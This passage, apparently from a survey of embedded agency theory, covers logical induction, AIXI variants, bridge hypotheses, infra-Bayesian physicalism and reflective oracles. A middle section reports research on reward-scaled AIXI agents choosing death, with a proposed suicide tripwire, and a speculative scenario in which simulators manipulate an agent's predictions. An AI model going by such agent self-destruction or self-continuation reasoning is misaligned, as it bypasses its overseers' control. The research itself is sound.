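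A logical inductor also can't have lasting certainty about some general laws. It may come to expect that W won't print three 0s in a row on any particular days, but if Peano arithmetic can't prove the general law, the law's price will settle below $1, even if it reaches $1 on some days. The inductor has this limit because it is computable. Certainty after checking every instance would require Gaifman's condition, and no program can compute coherent probabilities that also satisfy it.

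The algorithm's inventors call it "ultimately impractical". It has to account for an ever-growing number of traders and find prices for all their sentences at once. It also has no way to favour questions that a decision depends on, so an agent that needs to know by tomorrow whether it will rain can't make the algorithm concentrate on W.

Researchers still use logical induction as a theoretical standard. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to sentences it has neither proved nor disproved. Its example is an agent predicting whether an opponent will cooperate. An agent that relies on proof alone learns nothing unless it finds a proof within its time limit, while a logical inductor can adjust its confidence as it learns of related proofs.

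### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. Standard theories of rational choice assume logical omniscience, which is unrealistic and, in some cases where the environment contains a description of the agent, contradictory. The paper therefore defines a rational agent as one that tests each efficiently computable hypothesis about rewards infinitely often and follows those whose predictions of high reward come true.

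For example, the agent might choose each day between a guaranteed 60 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if W prints a 1 for a day slightly beyond what the agent can compute. One hypothesis is that taking the ticket will earn an average of 90 cents. The agent tries the ticket from time to time, and if the average holds up, it should take the ticket regularly. A hypothesis that predicts $2 will soon lose credibility. The agent never has to assign a probability to any sentence about W. It only has to observe how much it earns from its choices.

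An agent can keep testing a hypothesis forever without losing much reward, since the tests can become rarer. If it tests the hypothesis in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes only 20 tests in the first million rounds. The requirement would also help the agent that always turns left because it underestimates the right-hand road, provided that some efficiently computable hypothesis predicts a higher reward on the right. But repeated testing makes sense only if the agent survives its mistakes. If testing a hypothesis means draining the coolant from a reactor, the agent should not test it even once, and to reject it in advance the agent needs a world model that it has reason to trust.

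Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, which describes the strategies such agents can settle on when they play games against each other. Both theories replace omniscience with a competition among efficient programs, but they differ in how the programs are judged. In logical induction, the deductive process eventually settles bets about any provable or refutable sentence, whatever the reasoner does. A boundedly rational inductive agent judges hypotheses by the rewards they bring, so it can act without a theorem-prover, but it learns about the world only to the extent that the world affects its rewards.

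### Heuristic estimation

Both approaches depend on a track record. For example, the price of rain on day 60 depends on how often W printed a 1 on earlier days. Someone who had not yet run W could still read its code. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), from the Alignment Research Center, examines how to turn such reading into an estimate. Its principle is to presume that two quantities are independent until an argument shows otherwise.

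Suppose W prints a 0 only when its humidity and temperature subroutines both return "no", and each does so 30 per cent of the time. Presuming the two are independent, a reader estimates that 9 per cent of days are dry. She then notices that both subroutines depend on the same wind variable in the same way, so they always return "no" together, and she raises her estimate to 30 per cent. Her estimate rests on an argument about how the program works, not on a proof or on running W on sample inputs, and a better argument could overturn it.

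Christiano and colleagues call a procedure that turns arguments of this kind into numbers a heuristic estimator. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes what such an estimator would have to do for circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. If a circuit outputs 1 on every input, some argument should lead the estimator to rate this as plausible. For most circuits that sometimes output 0, no argument should lead it to rate the same claim as plausible. This is hard to achieve because whoever supplies the arguments can leave out the dependencies that count against a conclusion. The main open problem in the 2022 paper is whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid uses of the presumption without also accepting spurious ones.

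*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores the further requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimates for programs like W are usually five points too low, it should already have raised them. The self-trust theorem gives a logical inductor a similar property in the long run. Logical inductors have been proven to exist, but the theory is of little help with a single program that has no similar programs to compare it with. Heuristic estimation addresses that case, though it still lacked a working definition in the 2022 paper.

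### What a world model still needs

A theory of logical uncertainty describes how an agent should form beliefs about W once it has W. Even a perfect logical inductor would assign probabilities only to sentences that someone had written down. Demski and Garrabrant list logical uncertainty as one of several open problems about embedded world models, alongside the problem of moving between descriptions of the same world at different levels of detail.

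This difficulty didn't show in the weather example because W printed one bit per day, in step with the agent's sensor. A program that simulated a whole planet would produce an enormous history of air, water and rock. That history might contain ten thousand rain sensors, one of them connected to a computer that is trying to predict W. The agent can't use its record as evidence for or against W until it has a sentence that identifies its own sensor in the history. If its goal is to keep a town dry, it also needs a sentence that identifies the town. It still has no definition of which programs contain an agent like itself.

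## Modelling a world that contains the agent

Naturalized induction is the problem of learning, from observations, about a world that contains and computes the learner. One difficulty is that an agent that suspects it lives on a simulated planet has to work out which of the planet's sensors is its own. Soares thinks that stating this problem as precisely as Solomonoff stated his induction problem would be a significant advance in itself. Like Solomonoff's, the statement would have to specify which worlds are possible, how to score the agent in each, and how much weight to give each world.

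### The three questions again

Any Turing machine could be the environment of Solomonoff's agent, but an embedded agent can only be in a world that runs it. The possible worlds therefore depend on the agent, and identifying them requires a test of whether a given machine runs a given algorithm. A strict test might look for the algorithm's text in the machine's memory. It would miss a world that simulates atoms, where the algorithm exists only as currents in a simulated chip. A lenient test might accept any translation between the machine's states and the algorithm's. But a long enough lookup table can match the successive states of a waterfall to the steps of a chess program, so this test would accept almost anything.

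The possible worlds must also include the real one. Soares notes that the Standard Model, the current theory of particle physics, seems computable to any finite precision, which suggests that Turing machines are enough to model it. But the world looked Newtonian to earlier scientists, and an agent meant to surpass its makers' scientific knowledge shouldn't depend on their physics being right.

Scoring is harder because an embedded agent can interfere with its own test. Suppose the agent is scored by log loss on what its camera records, and its loss is 1 bit per observation when the camera faces the street. It could reduce that loss to zero by taping over the lens and predicting black forever. Building a telescope would teach it far more about the world but might increase its loss, because the new images are harder to predict. It is also unclear whose predictions should count after something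 in the environment alters the agent's memory or the agent connects itself to a second computer.

Weighting worlds by simplicity requires counting the information needed to locate the agent in each world, as well as the length of the world's program. If only program length mattered, the short program that runs every possible program would have more weight than almost any detailed theory of physics. Yet that program predicts nothing about the agent's observations until someone specifies where the agent is in its output.

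### The Heating Up game

Soares uses a small game to show why the agent's place in the world matters. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize with action P, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open with action X and take all ten, for a reward of 10. But X requires reversing a hash, which means finding an input that a scrambling function turns into a given output. This takes a lot of computation, which produces heat. The box has a thermometer, and if the agent gets too hot, the box destroys itself and the prizes, and the reward is 0.

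Four programs might play the game as follows:

| How the program chooses | Action | Too hot? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes a prize without further thought | P | No | 1 |
| It searches for the input, then gives up | P | Yes | 0 |
| It searches until it finds the input | X | Yes | 0 |
| It finds the input by an efficient shortcut | X | No | 10 |

The first two programs take the same action but get different rewards, and so do the last two. No environment in the Legg-Hutter measure can behave this way, because those environments receive only the agent's actions. Two agents that take the same actions in the same environment must therefore have the same expected reward.

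Treating heat as a second output would not repair the measure, because an agent can't set its temperature independently of how it thinks. The reward rule would be easy to write down if the agent could choose "X, while staying cool", but AIXI's formula would select that option because it earns the highest reward, even if no program could find the input without overheating. As Soares says, whether a clever agent could manage X without getting too hot depends on the particular environment and the agent's hardware.

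Scoring an agent by what it could have done requires finding the agent in the environment and defining its alternatives. If the agent and the environment are both deterministic, those alternatives are impossible, as they were for the two identical programs in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Space-time embedded intelligence

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a definition that compares whole programs instead of actions. In their theory of space-time embedded intelligence, the environment runs the agent and can modify it. In outline, the best agent is

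$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi:\,\ell(\pi)\le l}\ \sum_h \rho(h\mid\pi)\,u(h)$$

Here π is the initial program that the designers run, and l is its maximum length in bits. A history h records what happens afterwards, u(h) is how good that history is, and ρ(h | π) is its probability if they run π.

This definition can express the Heating Up game. If a program would overheat while searching for the input, ρ assigns high probability to histories in which the box destroys the prizes, so the program scores badly. The designers only ask what would happen if they started each available program. They don't have to separate a program's heat from its actions or ask what it would have done if it had been a different program.

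Orseau and Ring described several degrees of embeddedness, the most extreme of which treats the agent as just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Soares objects that the designers must supply ρ, which already represents their beliefs about the environment. The definition therefore describes the problem people face in building an agent, but explains little about how an agent should form its own beliefs.

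Both complaints concern the same gap. If the designers already know the input that opens the box, the best program can have it built in and learn nothing. If they don't, the best program may have to learn, but the formula doesn't show how. AIXI's definition is more informative because it includes a method, which is to reweight the programs that fit the data and plan with those that remain.

### Joint AIXI

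Wyeth and Hutter make a smaller change to AIXI. The original has probabilities for what the environment will do in response to its actions, but none for the actions themselves. Their variant, joint AIXI, applies the universal prior to the whole record of actions and percepts (a percept is an observation together with a reward), as if a single program had produced both. To predict the percept e that would follow an action a after a history h, it computes

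$$P(e\mid h,a)=\frac{\xi_U(h\,a\,e)}{\xi_U(h\,a)}$$

where ξ_U is the universal prior over complete records.

The agent's own choices then become evidence about the world. Suppose an agent has two equally weighted hypotheses about a lever. Under the first, pulling it pays a dollar, and the agent has a 90 per cent probability of pulling it. Under the second, pulling it gives a shock, and that probability is 10 per cent. When considering a pull, ordinary AIXI assigns the dollar a probability of 50 per cent. Joint AIXI assigns it 90 per cent, because it treats the pull as evidence for the first hypothesis. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for as well as by what it would cause. That makes sense if the world contains copies of the agent whose choices match its own, but in other cases it can resemble wishful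 thinking.

#### An environment that copies the agent

The simplest test is an environment that returns the agent's last action, 0 or 1, as its reward. AIXI's prior handles this easily because the probability it gives to the entire sequence of correct rewards never falls below some fixed positive number, so its total log loss is bounded.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that there is a sequence of actions on which joint AIXI's probability for the correct rewards falls to zero, which makes its total loss infinite. They adapt a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it. A person would spot that pattern immediately, but no program can print the other bits of the sequence on which joint AIXI fails, so no deterministic program in the class prints the whole record. The prior has to predict actions and rewards together, and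 the difficulty of predicting the actions interferes with predicting the rewards, which would otherwise be easy.

Solomonoff normalization prevents this failure in deterministic environments. The universal prior's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1, because some programs never print another bit. Normalization divides each probability by their sum, so that they add up to 1. In any deterministic environment, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct percept then approaches 1 over any infinite sequence of interactions.

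The two theorems together show that, in the copying environment, the original version keeps assigning a substantial probability to there being no next bit, rather than to the wrong bit. At some point, for example, it might give the correct reward a probability of 70 per cent and the wrong one almost zero. Normalization would raise the 70 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, which it couldn't do if the missing 30 per cent were on the wrong reward.

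#### What happens when the agent chooses for itself

In the negative theorem, an adversary chooses the actions. A deployed joint AIXI would choose its own and might never produce the sequence that defeats it. The usual convergence theorems don't apply either, because its policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so its actions need not fit any of them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore leave open whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. They think the problem is neatly resolved by reflective AIXI, which can include its own policy among its hypotheses.

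The positive theorem does cover actions that the normalized agent chooses for itself, but it guarantees predictions only about those actions. If the agent always sends 0 to the copying environment, it can learn to predict a reward of 0 perfectly without learning that sending a 1 would earn a reward. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence and doesn't cover random environments, and Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to them.

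Even a complete success would not cover the Heating Up game, because joint AIXI's record includes the agent's actions but not the computation that led to them. The agent therefore cannot compare a way of finding X that produces a lot of heat with one that doesn't.

### Whether AIXI can represent its own death

The probability that joint AIXI gives to there being no next bit has a natural interpretation that bears on a common criticism of the original AIXI. Critics claim that AIXI cannot represent its own destruction because its policy is not part of the world it models. In a standard example, it drops an anvil on its own head because its model leaves out the possibility that this would stop it from thinking.

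Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AIXI does have a representation of death. An agent's policy chooses an action in response to a history that ends with a percept. If the environment returns no percept, the agent never acts again, and they call this event death. In an environment ν, the probability of death after history h and action a is

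$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_e\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

If the probabilities of all possible percepts add up to 0.9, for example, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying.

Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximizing agent treats the possibility of death exactly like the possibility of entering a permanent state in which every reward is 0. AIXI can therefore take death into account without an explicit concept of it.

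#### How the scale of rewards changes the agent's attitude

Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's preferences, but here it does, because the value of death stays at 0. Suppose an agent will earn 0.3 on each of its two remaining steps unless it jumps off a cliff. Staying alive is worth 0.6 and jumping is worth 0, so it stays alive. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −1.4 and jumping is still worth 0, so it jumps.

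Martin and colleagues prove that if all rewards are negative and some action leads to certain death, an agent that already knows its environment will take such an action. They tentatively suggest using this behaviour as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was capable enough to do so, instead of continuing to improve itself. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk and that it would be difficult to design a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself.

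#### Why survival makes AIXI confident

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate the risk of death. Suppose AIXI faces a 10 per cent chance of death at every step and considers two hypotheses, each with a starting probability of one half. One includes the risk, while the other predicts the same percepts without it. Every step that AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the hypothesis that includes the risk by 0.9.

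| Steps survived | Probability of the risky hypothesis | Estimated risk at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The real risk remains 10 per cent throughout. Martin and colleagues show that under the Solomonoff prior, AIXI's estimated probability of death goes to zero along the history it lives through, whether or not its environment is safe. The agent's death is the only event that could count as evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from it.

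This reasoning applies Bayes' rule correctly. If half of a large group of agents lived in safe worlds, nearly all of those still alive after 50 steps would be in safe worlds. But the few survivors in risky worlds would be badly mistaken, and nothing they experienced could correct them.

AIXI may nevertheless continue to believe that actions it never takes could kill it. In another example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never observes itself surviving a jump, which would be evidence against the hypothesis that jumping is fatal. It becomes convinced that it will go on living, but not that it would survive a jump.

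AIXI can represent the end of its observations, so the broadest form of the criticism is wrong. But an anvil might damage the agent without stopping it, for instance by making it choose worse actions afterwards. None of AIXI's hypotheses allow the environment to change the agent's policy in this way.

AIXI also has no direct evidence about what it would observe after a fatal blow. It could watch anvils crush other computers, but a program that fits its experience so far might either print black pixels forever or stop printing once AIXI's own camera is crushed. The outcome depends on the part of the program that converts physical events into observations.

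### Bridge hypotheses

A physical theory describes things such as particles and fields, whereas an agent's observations are things like "pixel 12 is red". To predict observations from the theory, the agent must add a claim about which physical events correspond to which observations. Rob Bensinger of MIRI discussed such claims in 2013 and called them bridge hypotheses.

The agent can only test the two parts together. If pixel 12 turns red, the object in view may be red, or it may be blue and the camera may have crossed wires. In Solomonoff's framework, the natural approach is to weight each pair by its total length. A physical theory T with a bridge B gets the weight

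$$2^{-(\ell(T)+\ell(B))}$$

and the agent discards pairs that contradict its observations. For example, one theory might take 300 bits and need a 900-bit bridge, while another takes 340 bits and needs an 850-bit bridge. If both pairs fit the data, the agent considers the second 1,024 times as probable because it is 10 bits shorter overall. Its physics is more complicated, but the agent's camera happens to be easier to describe in its terms.

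Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, argue that this is the wrong structure for a hypothesis. People usually prefer short programs because the laws of nature seem simple. But the bridge is likely to be longer than the laws, since it has to pick out one computer in the universe and specify how to read its sensors. A prior that penalizes this extra length no longer measures the kind of simplicity physicists care about.

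#### A towel over the camera

Their best-known example is an agent whose camera someone has covered with a towel, turning every pixel black. The agent might consider the hypothesis that physics works normally until all the pixels are black, and then a fundamental constant changes. The exception is easy to state in terms of pixels. If it takes 20 extra bits, the hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, and no observation made before the towel covers the camera can lower that ratio.

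A physicist would consider the hypothesis far less plausible than that, because the laws of nature would have to single out one camera and respond to a towel. Describing that exception in terms of particles would take an extremely long statement. The agent considers the hypothesis more plausible only because its hypotheses describe the world from its own point of view.

The dualistic view also makes it hard for an agent to use theories about how it came to exist. The theory of evolution explains why people are here, and it also helps them predict that heavy antibiotic use will produce resistant bacteria. A dualistic agent takes its own existence for granted, so it can't treat that existence as evidence for a theory that explains it.

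#### How much a long bridge costs

An agent has to learn the bridge only once. For Solomonoff induction, learning a bridge of 8,000 bits adds at most about a kilobyte of log loss, which is little for an agent that observes the world for years. Kosoy and Appel argue, however, that practical algorithms may lose much more. If an agent earns a reward only by entering the right password of n bits, it may need about 2^n attempts, which is more than a billion even for a short password of 30 bits. They add that even a rare misprediction can be important.

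Guessing a password is a poor comparison, because a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the right one, whereas a bridge that places the camera slightly too far to the left will still predict most of each image, and the agent can improve it gradually. The objection about rare mistakes is stronger, because a limit on total log loss does not prevent one disastrous error.

Kosoy told Filan about a more exotic danger, which she credits to Paul Christiano. Intelligent beings in a universe with simple laws might simulate the agent's surroundings and write the results somewhere easy to describe. If this made the hypothesis 100 bits shorter, the agent would consider itself 2^100 times as likely to be in the simulation as in the ordinary world. The simulators could copy its real observations for years, then predict something false when a wrong decision would be irreversible. Kosoy admits that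 this sounds absurd but finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it. The argument requires that some short program contain beings who want to influence the agent's world and can work out what it observes, which the prior's definition doesn't guarantee.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Infra-Bayesian physicalism replaces the bridge with a search for the agent's own program. A hypothesis describes the universe from no particular point of view. The agent, which can know its own source code, looks for places where the universe runs that code and checks which inputs the code receives there. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to observe those inputs.

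Each hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and the outputs of programs. It must cover both because a physical event, such as a number appearing on a screen, can depend on what a program outputs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the universe runs.

#### How to tell whether a universe runs a program

The test compares what the physical world would be like if the program had different outputs. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1. If a lamp would be green if the output were 0 and red if it were 1, the universe runs the program. If everything would look the same either way, there is no reason to think it does.

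Intermediate cases are possible too. The lamp might be green with a probability of 90 per cent if the output is 0, and 40 per cent if it is 1. The total variation distance d between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, which here is 0.5. Kosoy and Appel show that, for an agent with no other information about the output,

$$\text{highest probability that the program is not running}=1-d$$

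so the agent can be sure that there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the program is running.

By this test, the waterfall also doesn't count as running a chess program. One can match the water's motion to the program's steps, but the water would fall the same way whatever move the program chose.

To check whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room, the agent considers its own program with a red room as input. If, under the hypothesis, the world would look different if the program responded by raising the left hand instead of the right, then the hypothesis implies that the program is running on that input. The hypothesis needs no separate rule connecting the room to the agent's camera.

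When Filan asked in his interview about universes with one or ten copies of the agent, Kosoy replied that the theory doesn't distinguish them if the copies receive the same inputs. She considers the number of copies ill-defined anyway. Two servers in separate rooms might seem to run two copies of a program, but it is unclear whether a single computer that performs every calculation twice to catch errors also runs two.

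#### Choosing an action and scoring an agent

The theory depends on infra-Bayesian sets of probability distributions. A logically omniscient agent with a single ordinary probability distribution would already know what every program outputs, so it couldn't compare worlds in which the outputs differ. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave an output undetermined. It can then consider a possible policy by keeping only the distributions in which its program follows that policy. This gives meaning to the question of what would have happened if a deterministic agent had acted differently.

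The theory makes an exception for false memories. Someone might run the agent's program on a made-up history. If the agent had to plan for every such case, it could never trust its memory enough to learn. The theory therefore holds the agent responsible for its response to a history only if the universe also runs its program on the earlier parts of that history. Kosoy and Appel describe this definition as tentative.

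They also propose a way to score an agent with source code G:

$$g(G)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[L(\pi)\le L(G)\big]$$

L is the expected loss under the agent's prior, and ξ is a baseline probability distribution over policies. If only one in 1,024 policies drawn from ξ has an expected loss no higher than G's, the score is 10. Unlike the Legg-Hutter measure, this score counts what happens in the universe even if the agent never observes it. There is no counterpart to AIXI with an infinite score, and the score is undefined for uncomputable agents.

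#### The monotonicity principle

A physicalist agent's loss depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output. In the original theory, running more computations can never increase this loss. Kosoy told Filan that this requirement, called the monotonicity principle, was the most controversial part of the framework.

It arises because the agent can never be sure that a program isn't running. A description of the world in terms of atoms may reveal computations that a description in terms of tables and chairs leaves out, and there may always be a still finer description. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case, so if it wanted some program not to run, it would always assume that the program was running, whatever it did.

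The consequences conflict with common human values. The destruction of the universe has to be the worst possible outcome, and adding another universe can never make things worse, even if everyone in it suffers. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome. AIXI's designers could change its attitude to death by changing the scale of its rewards, but that isn't possible in this theory. In a review about a year after publication, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

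*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the requirement by changing the bridge transform. The original transform allows that every computation may be running. The new "conservative" version starts from the cases in which the universe runs as few computations as the hypothesis permits. An agent can then believe that some program isn't running, and can reasonably prefer that it isn't.

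The change probably has a drawback. Kosoy and Appel saw a direct tension between ruling computations out and ensuring that a more detailed description of the world only narrows the agent's uncertainty. An agent that uses a coarse description might conclude that no one is suffering, then have to abandon that conclusion when it uses a more detailed one. People also have to revise such beliefs, so the drawback may be worth accepting for a theory that can represent their values.

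In the 2021 paper, Kosoy and Appel established the basic mathematical properties of the bridge transform for finite sets, but they did not prove that a physicalist agent learns faster or loses less than a dualistic one. Kosoy later sketched a simple guarantee for Filan. If a harmless experiment would tell the agent which universe it was in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. The guarantee does not cover universes where trying the wrong experiment would destroy the agent.

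## Modelling other agents that model the agent

An embedded agent's world may contain other agents that are trying to predict it while it tries to predict them. More computing power doesn't remove this problem, because each agent's behaviour depends on what the others expect. In weather forecasting, by contrast, a bigger computer can be expected to help, because the forecast has no effect on the weather.

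### Two players who can read each other's code

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the problem with Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each runs the other's program to predict its choice, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither ever chooses.

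Suppose instead that both players could predict each other's choices correctly. If the first player is going to choose heads, the second foresees this and chooses tails. But the first player foresees that too and so chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption that it would choose heads. The same reasoning rules out tails.

The economist Ken Binmore concluded that a machine can predict the players of a game perfectly only if it isn't playing itself. Giving the players a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop, would not help. The device would let a player predict ordinary programs, but not opponents that also have the device, because they are no longer ordinary programs.

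Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players randomize. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only her own. Matching Pennies has just one, in which both players choose heads half the time. But a game theorist begins with a list of the players, which an agent that learns about its world from scratch lacks. As Fallenstein and colleagues point out, players in the physical world are objects like any others.

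### Grain of truth

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game can learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players know the rules of the game but not one another's strategies. Each has a prior over the others' strategies and plays the best response to its current beliefs. The proof requires what Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, meaning that each player must give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This is hard to arrange, because those strategies are themselves best responses to beliefs about strategies.

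*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies that contains the players' best responses. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma. Each considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever, along with the strategy that never defects first. Whatever a player's prior over this class, its best response is to cooperate until the other's defection seems likely enough and close enough, and then to defect. That response is in the class, so each player has considered the strategy the other will use. But if the players also consider tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response falls outside the class.

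Adding the missing response to the class may lead to an endless series of further additions, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. When the first player begins to consider the second's new strategy, its own best response may change. The second player must then consider that response, and its own best response may change too, and so on. The players need a class that already contains the best responses to beliefs about the class. The class of all possible strategies contains them, but it is too large for every member to have a positive probability.

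AIXI has the same difficulty. Its hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approximate with estimates that never decrease. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than that, so its hypotheses include no environment that contains a second AIXI. If two AIXIs meet, neither has a grain of truth, so the usual theorems don't guarantee that they will learn to predict each other. Leike and colleagues consider this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments in its hypotheses.

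### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues overcame this by giving agents and environments access to the same imaginary device, which they called a reflective oracle. A query consists of a program T and a fraction p, and it asks whether T outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. T may flip coins. It may also consult the oracle, even about itself. If T always halts with a 0 or a 1, the oracle must follow two rules:

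$$P(T=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{answer "yes"},\qquad P(T=1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{answer "no"}$$

When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Some programs never finish. Suppose T has a 30 per cent chance of outputting 1, a 50 per cent chance of outputting 0, and a 20 per cent chance of running forever. The oracle must answer "yes" for any p below 0.3 and "no" for any p above 0.5. In between, it has to assign the remaining 20 per cent to one output or the other. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the oracle that picks one dividing point, such as 0.42, and answers as if that were T's probability of outputting 1.

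Another program can locate this number by querying 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten queries narrow it down to an interval of width 1/1024. The program never has to run T, so it can't enter an endless chain of simulations.

#### A program that defies the oracle

Let T query whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 1 if the answer is "no" and 0 if the answer is "yes". If the answer is "yes" with probability r, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

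- If 1 − r were more than one half, the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time. Then r would be 1, and T would never output 1.
- If 1 − r were less than one half, the oracle would have to answer "no" every time. Then r would be 0, and T would always output 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so T must output 1 with probability exactly 0.5. At that probability the oracle can randomize, and it answers "yes" half the time. If T asked about 0.3 instead, then by the same argument it would output 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle would answer "yes" with probability 0.7.

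The program D, used in the proof that coherent probabilities are uncomputable, could falsify any estimate because it read the estimate before it acted. T can't do this because the oracle makes a fresh random choice each time. The oracle is right about T's probabilities, but it doesn't reveal what T will do on a particular run.

#### Why such an oracle exists

To prove that reflective oracles exist, Fallenstein and colleagues use a table that lists the probability of a "yes" to each query and the probability that each program outputs 1. A correction procedure recalculates each program's entry from the program's next step, and changes each query's entry to what the current entries require. Any table that this procedure can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle, so they look for such a table.

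A graph of the new r against the old shows the correction for the defiant program T. If the old r is below one half, T outputs 1 more than half the time, so the new r is 1. If the old r is above one half, the new r is 0. If the old r is exactly one half, the rules allow any new value, which adds a vertical line to the graph. This line crosses the diagonal, where the new value equals the old one, at one half. Without the line, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 and never meet the diagonal. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends Brouwer's to maps that take a point to a set of points, and a generalization of Kakutani's theorem guarantees a solution for all queries at once.

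This proof doesn't provide a way to find an oracle, but Leike and colleagues describe a program that approaches one in the limit. At stage k, its table covers the first k queries on a list, and each answer's probability is a multiple of 2^(−k). The program runs the machines in those queries for k steps to check that nothing contradicts the table so far. It then extends the table to the next stage, and backtracks whenever it finds no consistent extension. Each stage has finitely many possible tables, so the program revises each stage finitely often and every entry eventually settles, although nobody can tell when an entry has settled.

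An oracle that a program can approach in this way is limit-computable. A reflective oracle therefore can't serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a program could use it to calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer to a question about the program itself, and then do the opposite. Unlike T, this program would act on a definite calculation, so the oracle could not avoid the contradiction by randomizing.

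### How agents use the oracle to choose

Fallenstein and colleagues' agent needs only one query to choose between two actions. Suppose the actions have expected utilities u₀ and u₁, both between 0 and 1. The agent considers a program E that simulates the results of both actions and outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2}$$

This probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent therefore asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is "yes". If u₀ is 0.8 and u₁ is 0.6, the probability is 0.4, so the oracle answers "no" and the agent takes action 0. If the actions are equally good, the agent's choice may be random.

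The world that E simulates may contain other agents of the same kind. This doesn't lead to a loop, because each agent makes only one query to the oracle and acts on the answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium. The agents don't need built-in randomized strategies, since the randomness comes from the oracle.

They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium. But if two drivers have to pick a side of the road, one oracle makes both keep left, another makes both keep right, and a third makes each choose at random, so they may crash. The oracle thus determines which equilibrium the agents play, a choice that real drivers settle by law or custom. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that their results make Nash equilibria look natural only to the extent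 that sharing an oracle is natural for the players.

### Reflective AIXI

Leike and colleagues apply the construction to AIXI. Their hypothesis class contains every environment that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can compute. An agent with the oracle can compute both its weighted average over these hypotheses and its best policy. A computable game against other agents of this kind is therefore one of its hypotheses, which gives each player a grain of truth. The class also includes opponents that follow any computable strategy. An agent that plans with this class is called reflective AIXI.

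A grain of truth lets an agent learn to predict what happens under the policy it follows. The implications for play depend on what the players know and how they choose. In the table, an equilibrium is "approximate" if every player's expected payoff is within a small amount ε of the best it could get.

| What players know at the start | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and one another's strategies | Best response | There are computable strategies, given the oracle, that form a Nash equilibrium |
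| The game, which repeats forever, but not the strategies | Best response to their beliefs | Play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium |
| Neither | Best response to their beliefs | No general guarantee |
| Neither | Thompson sampling | Each player's chance of being within ε of a best response approaches 1 |

The 2016 paper presented the second result as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its three authors, say that the paper did not fully state or prove this result, and they supply a proof. They also drop the earlier paper's condition that every player must know the others are Bayesian. They find it surprising that Bayesian players can reach an equilibrium with randomized strategies, because a Bayesian player always has a best response without randomness. However, that response may not be in the class, while a best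 response that lets the oracle break ties is in it.

#### Why the rules of the game matter

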